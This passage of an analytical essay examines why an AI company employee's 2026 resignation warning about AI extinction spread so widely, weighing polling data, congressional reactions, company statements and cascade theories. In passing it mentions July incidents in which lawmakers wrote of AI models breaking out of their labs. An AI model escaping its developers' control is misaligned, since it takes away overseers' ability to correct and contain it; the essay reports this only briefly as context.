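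Gold's version is much more likely. Three senators' offices could hardly have agreed on a plan, written a draft and collected comments in a day and a half. But Gold reported that the warning had "jolted" some lawmakers awake and that the bill might appear the following week, so the resignation may have sped it up. Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, while Coxon was warning mainly about self-improving AI.

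Fear of catastrophe wasn't new in Congress. *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes the April meeting where Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race meant "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, doubted that Congress would put safeguards in place before it was too late. Representative Ted Lieu, who renewed his call for AI "kill switches" after the resignation, was the congressman on Heaven's list in 2023.

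The companies' statements fit the same pattern. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for a national safety law on 9 September, but he cited the growing ability of AI models, including OpenAI's own, as the reason. Johnston (2026) reported in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace AI development. The word "pace" goes back to July, when Anthropic's co-founders signed a letter containing it. Amodei replied to Coxon directly, so the resignation probably affected when he spoke, but he may have held the opinion for months.

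### Why this warning spread

The warnings that Lichtenberg compared with Coxon's offer a rough test of the competing explanations.

| Warning | Message | Majority against local data centres? | After the July incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | AI might cause a catastrophe | No | No |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI was putting products before safety | No | No |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Only just forming | No |
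| Staff letter, July 2026 | Government should support tools to pace AI | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Yes | Yes |

Leike's post and Coxon's would have read quite differently to an outsider, although Lichtenberg called them "nearly identical". Leike complained about priorities inside a company, while Coxon told readers that they might die within a few years and that the people responsible knew it. Michael, who disagreed with Coxon, still called the message "well-written". The threat and the short timeline probably helped it spread, although Hinton's warning was also about catastrophe and spread less.

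**The messenger.** Coxon was a 27-year-old who trained models, while Leike and Sharma had worked on safety. Readers may be more surprised by alarm from someone who builds models than from a safety researcher. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that Coxon had left two months before his shares would have vested, which gave readers another reason to believe him. But that can't explain the initial spread, because about four hours before Mills's scoop, the Associated Press had reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people.

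Hubinger's endorsement came early enough to matter. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* credits it with making the warning "vastly more explosive". Readers could no longer dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee, because a senior member of the company he had left agreed with him.

Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the companies, and that an organised, media-experienced network amplified Coxon's posts. Even if this is right, it explains the difference in reach only if the network did much more for Coxon than for Leike or Sharma. Comparing the first few hundred accounts that reposted each of them would test whether it did.

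By September, Americans were angry about data centres. In one survey Lichtenberg cited, 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity bills. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved to pause or restrict them. This anger probably made readers more receptive to a warning about AI companies, but the link is not entirely direct. Between Annenberg's two polls, opposition to local data centres rose sharply while pessimism about AI's effect on the country did not. If data centres were the main cause of interest in the resignation, that interest should have been highest in places with a local dispute. Regional search data could show whether it was.

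Lawmakers pointed to the earlier incidents in July. Trahan wrote about models breaking out of their labs, Hawley asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Sanders cited that attack in his announcement on 3 September. The incidents therefore explain lawmakers' attention at least as well as the resignation does.

With the midterms eight weeks away, politicians had a reason to comment on anything voters were discussing. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that voters trusted Republicans only slightly more than Democrats on AI, so both parties had something to gain. Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, described heavy spending by rival campaign groups funded by technology money. The elections help explain why politicians responded so quickly, but not why so many people read the posts overnight.

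The July staff letter is the most informative comparison. Its signers were more senior than Coxon, it came after the first incidents, and the public had already turned against data centres. If those conditions had been enough, the letter should have caused a similar reaction. Something more specific to September must also have mattered. It could have been the personal story, the blunt wording, Hubinger's reply or luck, but five cases are too few to tell which.

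### Availability cascades

Luck plays a large part in one explanation. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it to others, who do the same. This can happen whether the claim is true or false. Lichtenberg suggested that something like this happened to Coxon's posts, and pointed out that their enormous reach is therefore no evidence that he is more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

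In a related model, the information cascade, people can copy each other even when everyone is sensible. Suppose each person's own judgement of a warning is right 60% of the time, and people state their opinions one after another. The first two both say the warning is justified. The third privately thinks it isn't, but sees two opinions against one and goes along with them. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their endorsements add no information. The first two will both be right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so when they agree, the whole crowd is wrong 16/52, or 31%, of the time.

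Reposts by strangers fit this model well. Endorsements from Hubinger and Marks fit it less well, because they work at Anthropic and could judge the claim from their own experience. Their endorsements still aren't fully independent, since colleagues share information and influence each other.

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) complained that the press had spent weeks repeating doomsday claims with little basis in reality. This is roughly what a cascade would look like, although Bode blamed the technology industry for persuading journalists to repeat the claims. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained that the coverage gave readers too few answers.

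Johnston instead called the growing support for AI safety after the resignation a "preference cascade", in which people already hold an opinion but keep quiet until enough others have spoken. Tegmark was hoping for this in 2023. Both kinds of cascade can produce the same surge of posts, but a preference cascade should change only what people say in public, whereas an availability cascade should change what they privately believe.

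Anonymous surveys could tell them apart, and the little evidence available favours the preference cascade. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans in an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac's measure of whether people expect AI to harm them was almost the same after the resignation as in March. Neither result is decisive, because people may not have meant the first answer very seriously and the second question isn't about extinction.

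### Salience after the resignation

The best evidence that ordinary people gave AI a higher priority comes from Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm. It tracks issues using maxdiff, in which people see several issues at a time and pick the most important, so one issue can rise only if others fall. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues early in the year, and Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked it 30th of 40 in March. In both reports, AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue. According to Johnston, the firm found after the resignation that AI's salience had risen more in a week than in the past year.

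This result is stronger because the comparison is with a year in which AI was already the fastest-rising issue. It also fits the polls that put the economy and healthcare far ahead, since an issue can climb from 29th to 15th without becoming anyone's main reason to vote. But Johnston gave no figures for the rise, so its size is unknown, and one week is too short to tell whether it lasted.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacked an earlier Blue Rose report on AI as designed to find messages that help Democrats. Robert Atkinson, one of the experts at the April meeting in Congress, founded ITIF, a technology think tank. The criticism is a good reason to distrust questions that test political messages, but it matters less for changes in a simple ranking that Blue Rose repeats in the same form.

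Not every poll from September can be read this way. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. That figure can't be compared with the higher ones from earlier in the year, which can't be compared with each other either.

### Whether attention lasted

Attention stayed high for at least two and a half weeks. On 18 September the radio programme On the Media devoted much of its episode *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* to the subject, and Linehan and Bode were still writing about the coverage on 22 and 24 September.

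Committed opponents also paid attention to the warning and thought it was worth answering. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that criticised AI safety advocates, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine spiked immediately after the resignation. He chose the accounts because they were already pushing these arguments, so the data don't measure how common such criticism was among all users.

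Evidence from October onwards is much thinner. SmarterArticles published its essay on 12 October, but it was probably written in September, because it dates Hubinger's warning to "last week" when the warning was by then more than a month old. Someone counting news stories would take the essay as a sign of continuing interest, but it is weak evidence of attention in October.

After the midterms, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reported that voters in a poll of 3,000 preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by a double-digit margin. The poll, from a pollster that works for progressives, measured policy support and doesn't show how much people were thinking about AI. That AI was on its list of 17 issues suggests only that campaign professionals now considered it worth asking about.

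### What the resignation changed

| Claim about the Coxon resignation | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It caused a surge of discussion and news about AI and extinction | Supported | High |
| It led insiders and officials to state their positions publicly | Supported, since many replied to Coxon by name | High |
| It raised AI's salience among American voters within a week | Supported by one pollster, size unknown | Moderate |
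| It sped up work on AI safety bills | Plausible | Low to moderate |
| It caused Sanders's proposal or started the Senate bill | Contradicted by the dates | High |
| It made Americans more afraid of extinction | No comparable poll from just before and after | Very low |
| It raised attention for more than a month | Untested | Very low |

The claim about Congress is the most likely to change. The writer Claire Berlinski predicted, in a comment on Josh of Arc's essay, that the resignation would have no effect on Congress. Within two days, the resignation had affected what legislators said. But as of early December, Congress had passed none of the major proposals to regulate advanced AI, so the prediction was right if it referred only to laws.

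A better test will come in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. LaCasse reported in September that they were preparing a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. Creating one would require the party's chairs of existing committees to give up some of their influence over AI. Even if Democrats create it, the resignation could be only part of the reason, because Representative Bill Foster, who leads the effort with Lieu, said that voters at home already consistently raised AI as one of their top issues.
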